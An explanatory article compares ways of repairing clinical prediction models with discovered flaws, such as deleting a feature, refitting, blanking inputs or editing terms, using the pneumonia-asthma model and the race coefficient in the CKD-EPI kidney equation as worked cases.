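# Repairing clinical prediction models: whether removing a feature or re-running the analysis fixes a discovered flaw

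## What a discovered flaw is and what repairing it can mean

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate something, usually the probability of an outcome such as death during a hospital stay or a tumour in an image. Statisticians and engineers build one by fitting it to records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Some models are point scores that a doctor can add up on paper. Others are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) set during fitting.

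Fitting a clinical prediction model picks up whatever correlates with the outcome in past records, including things nobody would want to base care on. Suppose a hospital finds that its model for predicting deaths on the wards relies on the hour when a doctor ordered a blood test. Staff collect most routine samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round, and a sample at an unusual hour often means that somebody was worried about the patient. The hour therefore predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. The model still shouldn't rely on it, because moving the ward round to the afternoon would change the risk scores without any change in the patients. The hospital could try to repair the model by deleting the hour and running the analysis again.

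The proposal is reasonable but vague. People use "delete" for several operations that can produce quite different models, and "run again" for two activities, only one of which changes the model.

### The vocabulary

A *feature* is one piece of information that a model takes as input, such as the hour of the order, the patient's age, a diagnosis or a region of an X-ray. The *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Common clinical labels include death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, length of stay and diagnosis. *Bias in medical AI* points out that a diagnosis in the data is one care provider's subjective decision.

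A *black-box model* is one where people cannot directly see how it gets from input to prediction. It may be too complex, like a neural network that reads chest X-rays, or its owner may keep it secret, as a company can do with a risk score it sells. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) is referring to complexity when it describes the reasoning of such networks as obscure to both clinicians and developers. Secrecy matters as much for repair, because a hospital without access to a model's internals cannot remove anything from it.

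A *spurious predictor* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold, or that nobody should rely on, where the model is used. For example, *SHORTKIT-ML* cites earlier work in which the model of scanner used strongly predicted hip fracture labels. A *shortcut* is a rule that a model learns from one or more spurious predictors, such as "this scanner, so probably a fracture".

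Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) give a formal version in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a non-medical paper on choosing optimisation algorithms. They split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and call the label y. In training, s adds information about y that c lacks, so P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c). In use, s adds nothing, so the two probabilities are equal. This fits the scanner well but misses some flaws that matter to a doctor. Troponin is a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, and doctors order a troponin test when they suspect a heart attack. As Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, a model may learn to predict a higher risk of heart attack from the order itself. That association could hold at the next hospital, but the prediction would still only reflect the doctor's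 own suspicion. Whether to rely on a feature therefore depends on what the model is for, which can't be settled by comparing training data with later data.

A *proxy* is a feature that carries some of the same information as another feature because the two are correlated. For example, insulin on a medication list is a proxy for a diabetes diagnosis.

The usual measure of performance is the *AUROC*, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the models that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues built reached 0.89 for death in hospital, so it ranked a random patient who died above a random patient who survived 89% of the time. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a shortcut that works in the test data raises it just as a sound medical sign would.

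### Where the flaw can lie

A flaw in one input is the easiest to deal with, at least in principle. The hour of a blood test, for example, has its own column in the data, so it is clear what to remove.

Often the unwanted information has no column of its own. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues studied this problem using data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. Their neural network, the model with the AUROC of 0.89, received no vital signs or test results. It used demographic details, what the hospital knew at admission, and the first day's billing charges, which list things clinicians had decided to do. A published model that used full medical records had reached 0.95, but at only two hospitals, so the comparison is loose. Much of what clinicians suspected can evidently be inferred from the charges, and this information is spread across them. The sample bill for a heart-attack patient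 lists troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring, so removing the troponin charge would still leave others that reflect the same suspicion.

The absence of a test can be informative. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* describes models that use "no bilirubin test on record" as a feature. Filling in missing values does not fully hide which ones were missing. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a separate model estimated the missing values among 39 blood measurements, but the prediction model still had partial access to the pattern of who had been tested. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) raises a further problem with images, where the cue a model uses may be invisible to people. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias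 and promoting transparency in health datasets*, warn that algorithms can infer attributes such as race without being explicitly trained to do so.

A flaw in the label leaves every input innocent. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, defined depression in three ways for the same 644,387 adults: by the patient's questionnaire score, by the provider's diagnosis code, or by agreement of the two. Someone with a high questionnaire score and no code counts as depressed under one definition and not under another. Testing habits can distort a label as well. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, observe that a label may record a lack of testing rather than disease, since a patient whom nobody tested can enter the data as a patient without the illness. (They use "proxy" for a measurable variable that takes the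 place of something harder to observe, such as a documented diagnosis for the disease itself. Where that variable is the outcome to predict, the trouble is in the label, and "stand-in label" is a less confusing name.)

The last location is the hardest to see, because every entry in the data can be correct. Patients in the records received treatment, and treatment changed what happened to them. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, use QRISK3 as an example, a formula for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Its developers included only people who were not taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) at the start, and ignored any statins that came later. The formula therefore estimates

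P(T ≤ t | X),

where T is the time to the event, t is ten years and X is what the doctor knows at the start, *under the prescribing habits of the doctors in the data*. Someone who reads the result as the risk without statins will read a number that is too low, and may withhold a statin from a patient who needs one. Counting treatment as part of the outcome has its own cost. If the label is "death or intensive care", *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains, the predicted risk is high for patients near death and also for patients to whom the hospital already gave priority for intensive care.

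Once doctors act on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the data collected afterward. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. Survival in the excluded group may then get worse, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, may not reveal this harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients after deployment and still rank patients well.

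These locations overlap. A model that rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk appears to have a flaw in one feature, but the cause may be how hospitals treated those patients. Someone who finds the flaw by looking at the features will tend to try to fix the features.

### Five repairs

| Repair | What stays fixed and what can change |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion without refitting | All other weights stay as they were, and each prediction moves only by the contribution that came out. |
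| Blanking the input at prediction time | The whole model stays as it was, and only the value that goes into it changes. |
| Retraining without the feature | The patients, their other features and their labels stay the same, and every weight can change. |
| Changing the training data or the label | The type of model and the fitting procedure can stay the same, while the examples or the outcome change, and the weights with them. |
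| Altering the internal representation | The inputs and labels stay the same, and the numbers that a neural network computes between input and prediction change. |

Deletion without refitting and retraining without the feature sound like two routes to the same place. Simple algebra shows how far apart they can end up. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, worked it out for a practical reason that had nothing to do with flaws: their model for emergency patients with acute heart failure needs 13 risk factors, and more than 30% of patients lacked at least one when the doctor had to decide. For a model fitted by least squares to a continuous risk score, the weights without the missing factors are

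θ = β_W + (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀV β_V.

W holds the remaining factors and V the removed ones, with one row per patient, and β_W and β_V are their old weights. The second term is a correction that comes from regressing the lost contribution, Vβ_V, on the remaining factors.

In an invented example, a model's score is 4A + 2B, where both features have mean zero and equal spread, and their correlation is 0.5. Deleting A without refitting leaves 2B. Retraining without A gives 4B, because B's new weight is 2 + 0.5 × 4. The weight doubles because B is a proxy for A and now accounts for part of A's contribution. If the correlation were zero, both repairs would give 2B.

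Sun and colleagues want the correction because it recovers information that the doctor would like to have. For a hospital that removed A because nobody should rely on it, the same correction brings some of A back through the remaining features. Deleting A without refitting avoids that but leaves weights that no longer suit each other, since B's weight of 2 was right only with A in the model. Which result is better depends on why A was removed.

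Blanking a feature requires a substitute for it, because most models need a value for every feature. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes this point and lists the options: zero, some default value, an average of the model's predictions over values taken from other patients, or an average over the values that are likely given this patient's remaining features. In a purely additive score, any fixed substitute has the same effect as deleting the feature and adding a constant to everyone's score, so patients rank the same as they would after deletion. The choice matters more in a decision tree or a neural network. For example, a model that was never trained on blanks will process a zero for blood potassium as a real measurement, at a level no living patient has, rather than as a missing value.

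In medical practice, the preferred way to handle a value missing at the bedside is to estimate it in real time from the patient's other data. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends this over dropping the feature or inserting the overall average. Estimation is sensible when the value was lost by accident. When the hospital blanked the feature on purpose, though, estimating it works against the repair, because it amounts to rebuilding the feature from its proxies.

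Changing the data or the label can address flaws that the other repairs cannot. If a model relies on a spurious predictor, developers can mask the part of the image that contains it, or resample the data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) describe drawing extra copies of under-represented combinations, such as fractures from a scanner with few fracture images, until the label and the spurious predictor are less strongly correlated. If the label is flawed, developers need a better one. If the flaw comes from past treatment, they can predict a different quantity, such as the risk if treatment never started. Van Geloven and colleagues call this hypothetical risk useful for treatment decisions but difficult to estimate because, among other assumptions, the analyst must have measured and corrected for enough of what influenced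 both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Hospital records often don't support this assumption.

The *internal representation* is the set of numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to prediction. Developers can edit it in a finished network. In the approach that Pahde and colleagues review, they collect examples with and without the unwanted cue, find a direction h in the internal numbers a that separates the two groups, and remove the part of a that lies along h each time the network makes a prediction. They can also reshape it during training. Müller and Berens tested networks that split the representation into one part for the disease and one for the unwanted attribute, and that minimise

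classification error + λ × (statistical dependence between the two parts),

where λ sets how much separation counts against accuracy. Both methods can reach cues without a column or an outline, such as a slight colour shift from one make of scanner. The risk is what Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". If the network encodes the colour of a lesion and the patient's skin tone with overlapping numbers, suppressing one weakens the other.

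A hospital using a vendor's secret model can make only one of these five repairs on its own. It can blank the input, provided it controls what data goes into the model.

### Two ways of running the analysis again

"Run it again" can mean retraining the model, which repeats the fitting procedure on the old data or on amended data and produces new weights. Patients may then get different scores.

Repair can also mean running the explanation method again. An *explanation method* estimates which inputs a model's prediction depended on, and many do this by removing features and measuring the effect. *Explaining by Removing* describes 26 of these methods in terms of three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure (such as one patient's prediction or the error over a whole dataset), and how to summarise the effects as a score for each feature. Running the method again doesn't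 change the model's predictions, but it can rank the features differently if the settings change. Replacing a feature with zero and averaging over similar patients, for example, measure different things about the same model. If a feature ranks lower in a second run, it may have lost influence, or the settings may have changed.

Feature ablation, a popular procedure, belongs to both meanings, which causes confusion. An analyst trains a second model without the feature and takes the loss of accuracy as the feature's importance. *Explaining by Removing* notes that the second model's predictions are not based on the original model. Suppose the data contain a near-perfect proxy for the hour of the blood test, such as a code for the night shift. The retrained model loses almost no accuracy, so the hour looks unimportant, however heavily the model on the ward depends on it. The small loss doesn't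 show that the repair succeeded either, because the new model may use the shift code exactly as the old one used the hour. Finding that out requires tests aimed at the shortcut itself.

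## Pneumonia risk: a model that learned asthma protects patients

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh tried to predict which people with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) put the cost that year at more than $3 billion. If a model could identify the patients who were unlikely to die, hospitals could send them home with antibiotics and admit the rest. That would save money, and most patients with mild pneumonia are more comfortable at home.

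The group had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 features that an emergency doctor would normally have, such as age, other diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings. The label was death in hospital, and 1,542 patients (10.86%) died there. The group trained its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All 14,199 had been in hospital, so the data included nobody who had received only outpatient care, which the model was supposed to recommend for low-risk patients.

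Cooper and colleagues compared eight kinds of model, one of which was a set of human-readable rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how it worked. One program searched the training data for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and the blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program chose a subset of these rules, and it could count the error of calling a dying patient low-risk up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite error. When the rules disagreed about a patient, the model took a vote in which stronger rules had more weight.

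One of the rules was HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, describes the rule with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The paper explains that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana's lecture slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

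This explanation is very plausible, but little published evidence supports it. Caruana and colleagues give neither the death rate among asthmatic patients nor the share who went to intensive care. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as an input but don't print the rule. Still, nobody involved seems to have believed that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and a model that had learned this could have led hospitals to send home the patients whom doctors were treating most urgently.

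### Three repairs for the neural network

The most accurate model was a neural network. Nobody could look inside it for an asthma rule, but Caruana and colleagues were certain that it had learned the same pattern, since it had learned from the same patients. They list three ways to repair it, without reporting a trial of any of them:

- train it again without the asthmatic patients;
- remove the asthma feature;
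- change the label of every asthmatic patient to "died", so that the network rates them as high-risk.

If the developers removed asthmatic patients from the training data, they would also have to remove the asthma input. The 1997 network received asthma as a 0 or a 1, and the standard training procedure changes each weight in proportion to its input's value. If every patient in the training data has a 0, the weights attached to the asthma input keep their random starting values, which then affect the prediction for any asthmatic patient. Without that input, the network would treat an asthmatic patient like someone without asthma who has the same other findings.

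Removing only the feature looks simpler, but in this dataset it might have achieved nothing at all. The inputs that Cooper and colleagues list include ten diseases, asthma among them, and then the "number of above disease conditions", from 0 to 10. Provided that the count matches the columns, anyone can work out who has asthma:

asthma = number of diseases − the sum of the other nine.

The network received all of these inputs, so after retraining without the asthma column, it could have recovered asthma exactly by subtraction. Whether it would have done so is unknown, but doing so would have improved its fit to the training data, because asthma did predict survival.

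Caruana and colleagues point out that changing the labels confuses receiving care with dying. The model's output for an asthmatic patient would no longer be the probability of any outcome. It would get asthmatic patients admitted, but it couldn't help a doctor tell a very sick one from a mildly sick one.

The group shelved the network anyway because they had no way to find out what else it had learned, not because asthma was too hard to fix. They knew about asthma only because a different model was readable. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If hospitals treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The group chose logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. Its weight for asthma was negative too, but a person could see that and change it to zero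 or to a positive number.

Choosing a readable model over the neural network probably lowered AUROC by one or two hundredths. On the 14,199 patients, the network's AUROC was about 0.02 higher. Caruana and colleagues also mention a much wider gap on a second dataset, 0.86 against 0.77, but that comparison overstates the network's advantage. The figures come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which tested eleven models on a group that included patients treated at home. Its logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how it selected features. The rule-based model reached 0.851 on the same test, close to the network's 0.863.

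### A model made of graphs

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a method that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It is called a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ is a baseline. Each f_j is a graph of how many points each value of one feature adds to or subtracts from the score. Logistic regression is the special case where all these graphs are straight lines. Each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the predicted risk most in the youngest patients.

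A total score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and a score of 0 corresponds to a 50% risk. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The fitting program first builds a graph for each feature, then adds pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. The final model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

| Model | AUROC on the 4,352 test patients |
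| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost (decision trees added one after another) | 0.8493 |
| Additive model, single terms only | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 |

The differences are small, and part of the gap to logistic regression comes from the inputs. Medical experts had grouped age and other continuous features into bands for the logistic regression, and the additive model lost about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues gave it the same bands. Still, the table shows that a readable model could match the opaque ones on these data.

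AUROC on the test set can't show whether any of the models is safe, because the asthmatic patients in that set had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, and rating them as low-risk raises the AUROC. A good repair would probably lower the AUROC a little, so someone who accepts only edits that preserve test accuracy would tend to reject the ones that matter.

The asthma graph again showed lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and recommend editing those two terms if further investigation confirms it. Later slides by Caruana, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, add heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. These findings partly support the decision to shelve the network,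 which had trained on the same columns and may have learned the other patterns too.

The pneumonia case also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a flaw. The 2015 paper lists a feature called "history of chest pain", while the 1997 paper lists "pleuritic chest pain" instead. The other 16 patient-history features are the same in both papers, so these two are probably the same column. Pleuritic pain is a sharp pain on breathing in, often a symptom of the pneumonia itself, whereas a history of chest pain suggests heart trouble. A doctor might well explain why the feature predicts survival differently depending on which name it had, and therefore edit the graph differently.

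### Deleting the asthma term

Because the score is a sum, deleting a term means setting its graph to zero for every patient. The developer can also redraw the graph so that asthma adds points. Neither change requires retraining, and the other 55 terms stay the same.

Deleting a graph could shift everybody's risk up or down. Caruana and colleagues prevent this by centring each graph: they subtract its average over the training patients and add that amount to β₀. Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma and that asthma lowers the score by 0.4. The centred graph then gives asthmatic patients −0.36 and everyone else +0.04. Deleting it raises asthmatic patients' scores by 0.36 and lowers the others' by 0.04, so the average change is 0.1 × 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.04 = 0. The average probability can still move slightly, because log-odds and probabilities are not proportional. Redrawing the graph, by contrast,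 can change the average score. If the developer raises the asthma value to +0.5 and changes nothing else, the average score goes up, and β₀ must be adjusted to keep the predicted overall death rate correct.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for making such edits with a mouse. On a call with a physician, the researchers used it on the pneumonia model to set the effect of asthma to zero. They describe this edit as conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk, and say that further experiments are needed to determine whether the model needs more adjustment.

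Deleting one graph may not remove everything the model has learned about asthma, because some of it may be in a pair term, such as asthma with age. Caruana's 2017 slides illustrate the problem with a toy model, y = 10x, which can be written as 5x + 5x or as 100x − 90x without changing its predictions. Deleting the first term leaves 5x in one case and −90x in the other. Weight can shift between single terms and pair terms in a similar way. Fitting the single terms first helps by keeping most of the weight in them, but a developer who wants to remove asthma from the model still has to delete every term that contains it. The 2015 paper shows five of the ten pair terms, and none of those five involves asthma.

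The disease count causes the same problem among the single terms. Adding 0.1 to the graph of each of the ten diseases and subtracting 0.1 per disease from the graph of the count changes no patient's score. But it does change the asthma graph, and so it also changes the model that remains if someone deletes that graph. How protective asthma looks in this model therefore depends partly on how the fitting program happened to divide the weight between the disease terms and the count.

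Asthma may also be missing from some patients' records. The database used the same code for "no asthma" and "asthma not mentioned", so some people with asthma were probably recorded as not having it. If they also got fast treatment and survived, the model would have linked their survival to other features they shared, such as wheezing. Deleting the asthma term wouldn't remove that link.

### Refitting without asthma

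Now suppose that the developer removes the asthma column and fits the model again. An invented example with two features is enough to show what can go wrong:

score = −0.4 × asthma + 0.1 × wheezing.

Wheezing is a mildly bad sign here. Suppose that 60% of the patients who wheeze have asthma, and 5% of those who don't. Without the asthma column, the only thing that the fitting procedure can use is wheezing, and wheezing now indicates a 55-percentage-point higher chance of asthma. Its new weight is

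0.1 − 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12.

Wheezing now appears to protect patients. The general formula for a single removed feature A and a remaining feature W is

new weight of W = old weight of W + (old weight of A) × δ,

where δ is the weight that W gets in a regression that predicts A from all the remaining features. With one yes-or-no feature left, δ is just the difference between the two percentages. This is the correction term from Sun and colleagues' equation, written for one feature. It is exact for least squares and approximate for logistic regression.

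Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. They usually worry about it when a study has failed to measure something, but here the developer creates it on purpose. The table shows four patients' scores, without the original baseline.

| Patient | Original model | Asthma deleted, no refitting | Refitted without asthma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No asthma, no wheezing | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
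| No asthma, wheezing | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Asthma, no wheezing | −0.40 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Asthma and wheezing | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

(The −0.02 is a change in the baseline, which takes account of the 5% of non-wheezers who have asthma. Centring would shift the whole middle column by a constant.)

Refitting removes only about half of the error for the patient with both asthma and wheezing. It also creates an error for the patient who wheezes but has no asthma, whom the original model had treated correctly. That patient goes from +0.10 to −0.14 and could now be sent home because other people who wheeze received good care. Deleting the term without refitting avoids both problems in this example. Training without the asthmatic patients also avoids them, because wheezing still adds 0.1 among everyone else, so its weight stays positive.

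The example is artificial, but Caruana and colleagues warn of the same effect in their own model, where adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining graphs because of correlations. They don't report by how much. The amount depends on δ, which depends on how well the other columns predict asthma. Those columns probably predicted it fairly well in the second pneumonia dataset, because they included wheezing, recent steroid use and whether the patient had been in intensive care for asthma in the past year.

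Removing one suspect feature can also make the model rely more on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows mathematically that, in linear models, removing one of two positively correlated spurious features increases the weight on the other. In the pneumonia data, chronic lung disease is an obvious candidate for this effect. If it already looks protective because of how doctors treated those patients, and many of them also have asthma, refitting the model without asthma would make chronic lung disease look even more protective.

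Developers can use the same arithmetic to find proxies. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes an audit in which the auditor fits one model with the sensitive feature and another without it, then compares how much each relies on the suspected proxy. For wheezing the two weights are +0.1 and −0.12, so the auditor would flag it. If the weight had stayed near +0.1, the auditor could conclude that the model uses wheezing for its own predictive value, not as a proxy for asthma. The test requires the training data and the removed feature, which a hospital that bought its model won't have.

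Refitting is still appropriate when the only problem with a feature is that it is unavailable, as in Sun and colleagues' heart-failure model. Kidney specialists later had to weigh whether to remove a feature from an equation already in clinical use or refit the equation without it.

### The risk of being sent home

Suppose a developer removes asthma from the model completely, leaving no pair terms, proxies or unrecorded cases to carry its effect. An asthmatic patient then gets the same score as an otherwise similar patient without asthma. This leaves the question of whether that score is right.

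For deciding whom to admit, it almost certainly isn't. Like QRISK3, the model estimates

P(death | X, with the care that these hospitals gave such patients),

where X is what the doctor knows on arrival. The doctor needs

P(death if sent home | X).

In an example with invented numbers, an asthmatic patient has a 5% risk of dying with intensive care and a 25% risk at home, while a similar patient without asthma has an 8% risk in an ordinary hospital bed. The original model predicts 5% for the asthmatic patient, and the repaired one predicts 8%. That is an improvement but still far below 25%, and the difference can't be detected from the data because they include no asthmatic patients who stayed at home.

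Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in the 1997 paper that they have to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with mild pneumonia, but it fails for anyone whose risk is low *because* of hospital care, as Caruana and colleagues believe is the case for patients with asthma. The cleanest test would be to assign patients at random to hospital or home, but Cooper and colleagues rule this out as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home.

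The second dataset included patients who had been treated at home, but it still couldn't show how the hospital patients would have done there. In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues used their network to decide where each of 686 test patients should be treated. It recommended home for 394, of whom five (1.3%) died or had severe complications. That looks as good as the doctors' own record, which was five of the 280 patients they had treated at home (1.8%). But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state that nobody knows what would have happened to these patients at home, and they assume that the outcomes would have been the same.

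The paper defends the assumption partly on the ground that the network recommended home only for patients at very low risk, since a stricter threshold leaves less room for harm. This would be a good argument if predicted risk measured only how sick patients were. When treatment has also lowered that risk, a strict threshold doesn't screen out patients who survived because of hospital care, and may even favour them. The paper's other defence, that the network took many patient characteristics into account, has the same problem, because the network learned from treated patients how those characteristics relate to risk.

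Caruana notes in his slides that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. It becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide on that care, so the flaw lies in this use rather than in the asthma feature. Deleting the asthma term stops the most visible damage, but estimating untreated risk requires other data, such as outcomes for comparable patients whom doctors did send home.

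### Train with it, then edit

Caruana concludes from the case that developers should keep a suspect feature during training, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and then delete or edit its term. He argues in the 2017 slides that dropping the feature beforehand, as most people would, hides the problem and makes it harder to correct.

The wheezing example supports both of his points. With asthma in the model, the suspicious weight of −0.4 is on asthma itself. Without asthma, the developer sees a weight of −0.12 on wheezing, has to guess where it came from, and can't delete wheezing without also losing the 0.1 it really contributes. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018), a fairness paper subtitled "Train Then Mask", starts from the same concern, that correlated features can act as proxies for a sensitive feature the developer has omitted.

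The rule works only as well as the suspect feature captures the problem, so it does little for patients whose records omit their asthma. It also needs a model whose parts a person can read and change separately. Caruana acknowledges that additive models are intelligible only if their features are, and that they perform worse than deep neural networks on raw images. No single pixel in an X-ray represents asthma, so there is no such feature to keep during training and delete afterwards.

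Someone also has to choose the new value. Zero is convenient for asthma because nobody has to estimate how dangerous asthma is. A positive number would probably be more accurate, but it would have to come from a doctor's judgement because the training data can't supply it. Less dramatic edits also require judgement. The pneumonia model predicted a sudden drop in risk after the age of 100, and Wang and colleagues flattened it because they had no robust evidence that such patients are safer. In their sample, the edit affected 28 patients, disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions of survival into predictions of death. They accepted this because wrongly withholding care from very old people seemed worse.

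Data scientists disagree about whether editing a model this way is legitimate. Wang and colleagues had seven of them try the tool on a model of loan defaults. One thought it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they wanted. That worry is fair, and the tool's log of edits only partly addresses it, because the log records edits whether or not they are justified. The argument for retraining is less convincing. Someone who retrains until a graph looks right has also decided what the answer should be, and the asthma case suggests that the graph may look right because the pattern has moved to a different one.

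## Kidney function: deleting the race coefficient versus refitting the equation

Comparing deletion with refitting in the pneumonia model required invented numbers, because nobody published what each repair did to the same patients. Kidney specialists have published that comparison for a formula they use every day. The formula has four inputs, its coefficients are all public, and researchers can check its output against a direct measurement of kidney function.

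Kidneys clean the blood by filtering it. The *glomerular filtration rate* is the volume they filter per minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. A clinic can measure it by injecting a tracer such as iohexol and timing how fast the kidneys clear it, but this is too costly and cumbersome for routine care. Laboratories instead calculate an estimate, the *eGFR*, from *creatinine*, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. A patient whose eGFR stays below 60 for three months meets the definition of chronic kidney disease.

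In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI (the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration) published the equation that guidelines went on to recommend. For a man with a creatinine of at least 0.9 mg/dL, it is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 [if Black].

Some of the constants differ for women and for people with low creatinine. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) explains that the group fitted its equations by least squares to logarithms, which turn the multiplications into a sum. Removing the 1.159 race coefficient is therefore the same operation as setting the asthma graph to zero.

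### Was the multiplier a flaw?

In the studies behind the equation, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured filtration. The multiplier corrects for this difference. Researchers suspected that a difference in muscle mass was the cause, according to Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues (2022), in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

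Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor predictor of any one person's muscle mass. A patient with one Black and one White parent could get two different results from the same blood sample, depending on which race was recorded. Because the multiplier raises the estimate of kidney function, it can also delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list.

Defenders of the multiplier worried about the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Such an estimate can lead to a patient being diagnosed with a disease they don't have or denied a useful drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a dosing simulation for 340 Black patients from early cancer drug trials. Without the multiplier, the number who would be ineligible for a drug or get an adjusted dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

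Whether deleting the race coefficient fixes the equation depends partly on where it is used. Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, found 12 studies that had tested equations with and without the multiplier in Black adults, and most favoured removing it. Six of the 12 came from Africa. Among 494 adults in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ivory Coast, the 2009 equation overestimated filtration by 13.3 with the multiplier and by 0.0 without it. The multiplier is a spurious predictor there because the pattern it encodes doesn't hold. The pattern does seem to hold in the United States, where the dispute is about whether doctors should rely on it.

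### The two repairs on the same people

Some US hospitals stopped applying the multiplier without refitting the equation. For a Black man of 52 with a creatinine of 1.4, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 66. Without the multiplier, his eGFR is 66 / 1.159, or about 57, and if later tests confirm this result, he has chronic kidney disease.

Inker and colleagues also refitted the equation to the same data without race. For men with a creatinine of at least 0.9, the new version is

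eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

This gives the same man 60.5, just above the threshold, so he is not diagnosed. It also gives 60.5 to a non-Black man with the same age and creatinine, who used to get 57 and now loses his diagnosis.

Inker and colleagues then compared the equations with measured filtration in 4,050 other people. The table shows median errors.

| Equation | Black participants (579) | Other participants (3,471) | Black participants' error relative to the others' |
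| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 higher |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 lower |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 lower |

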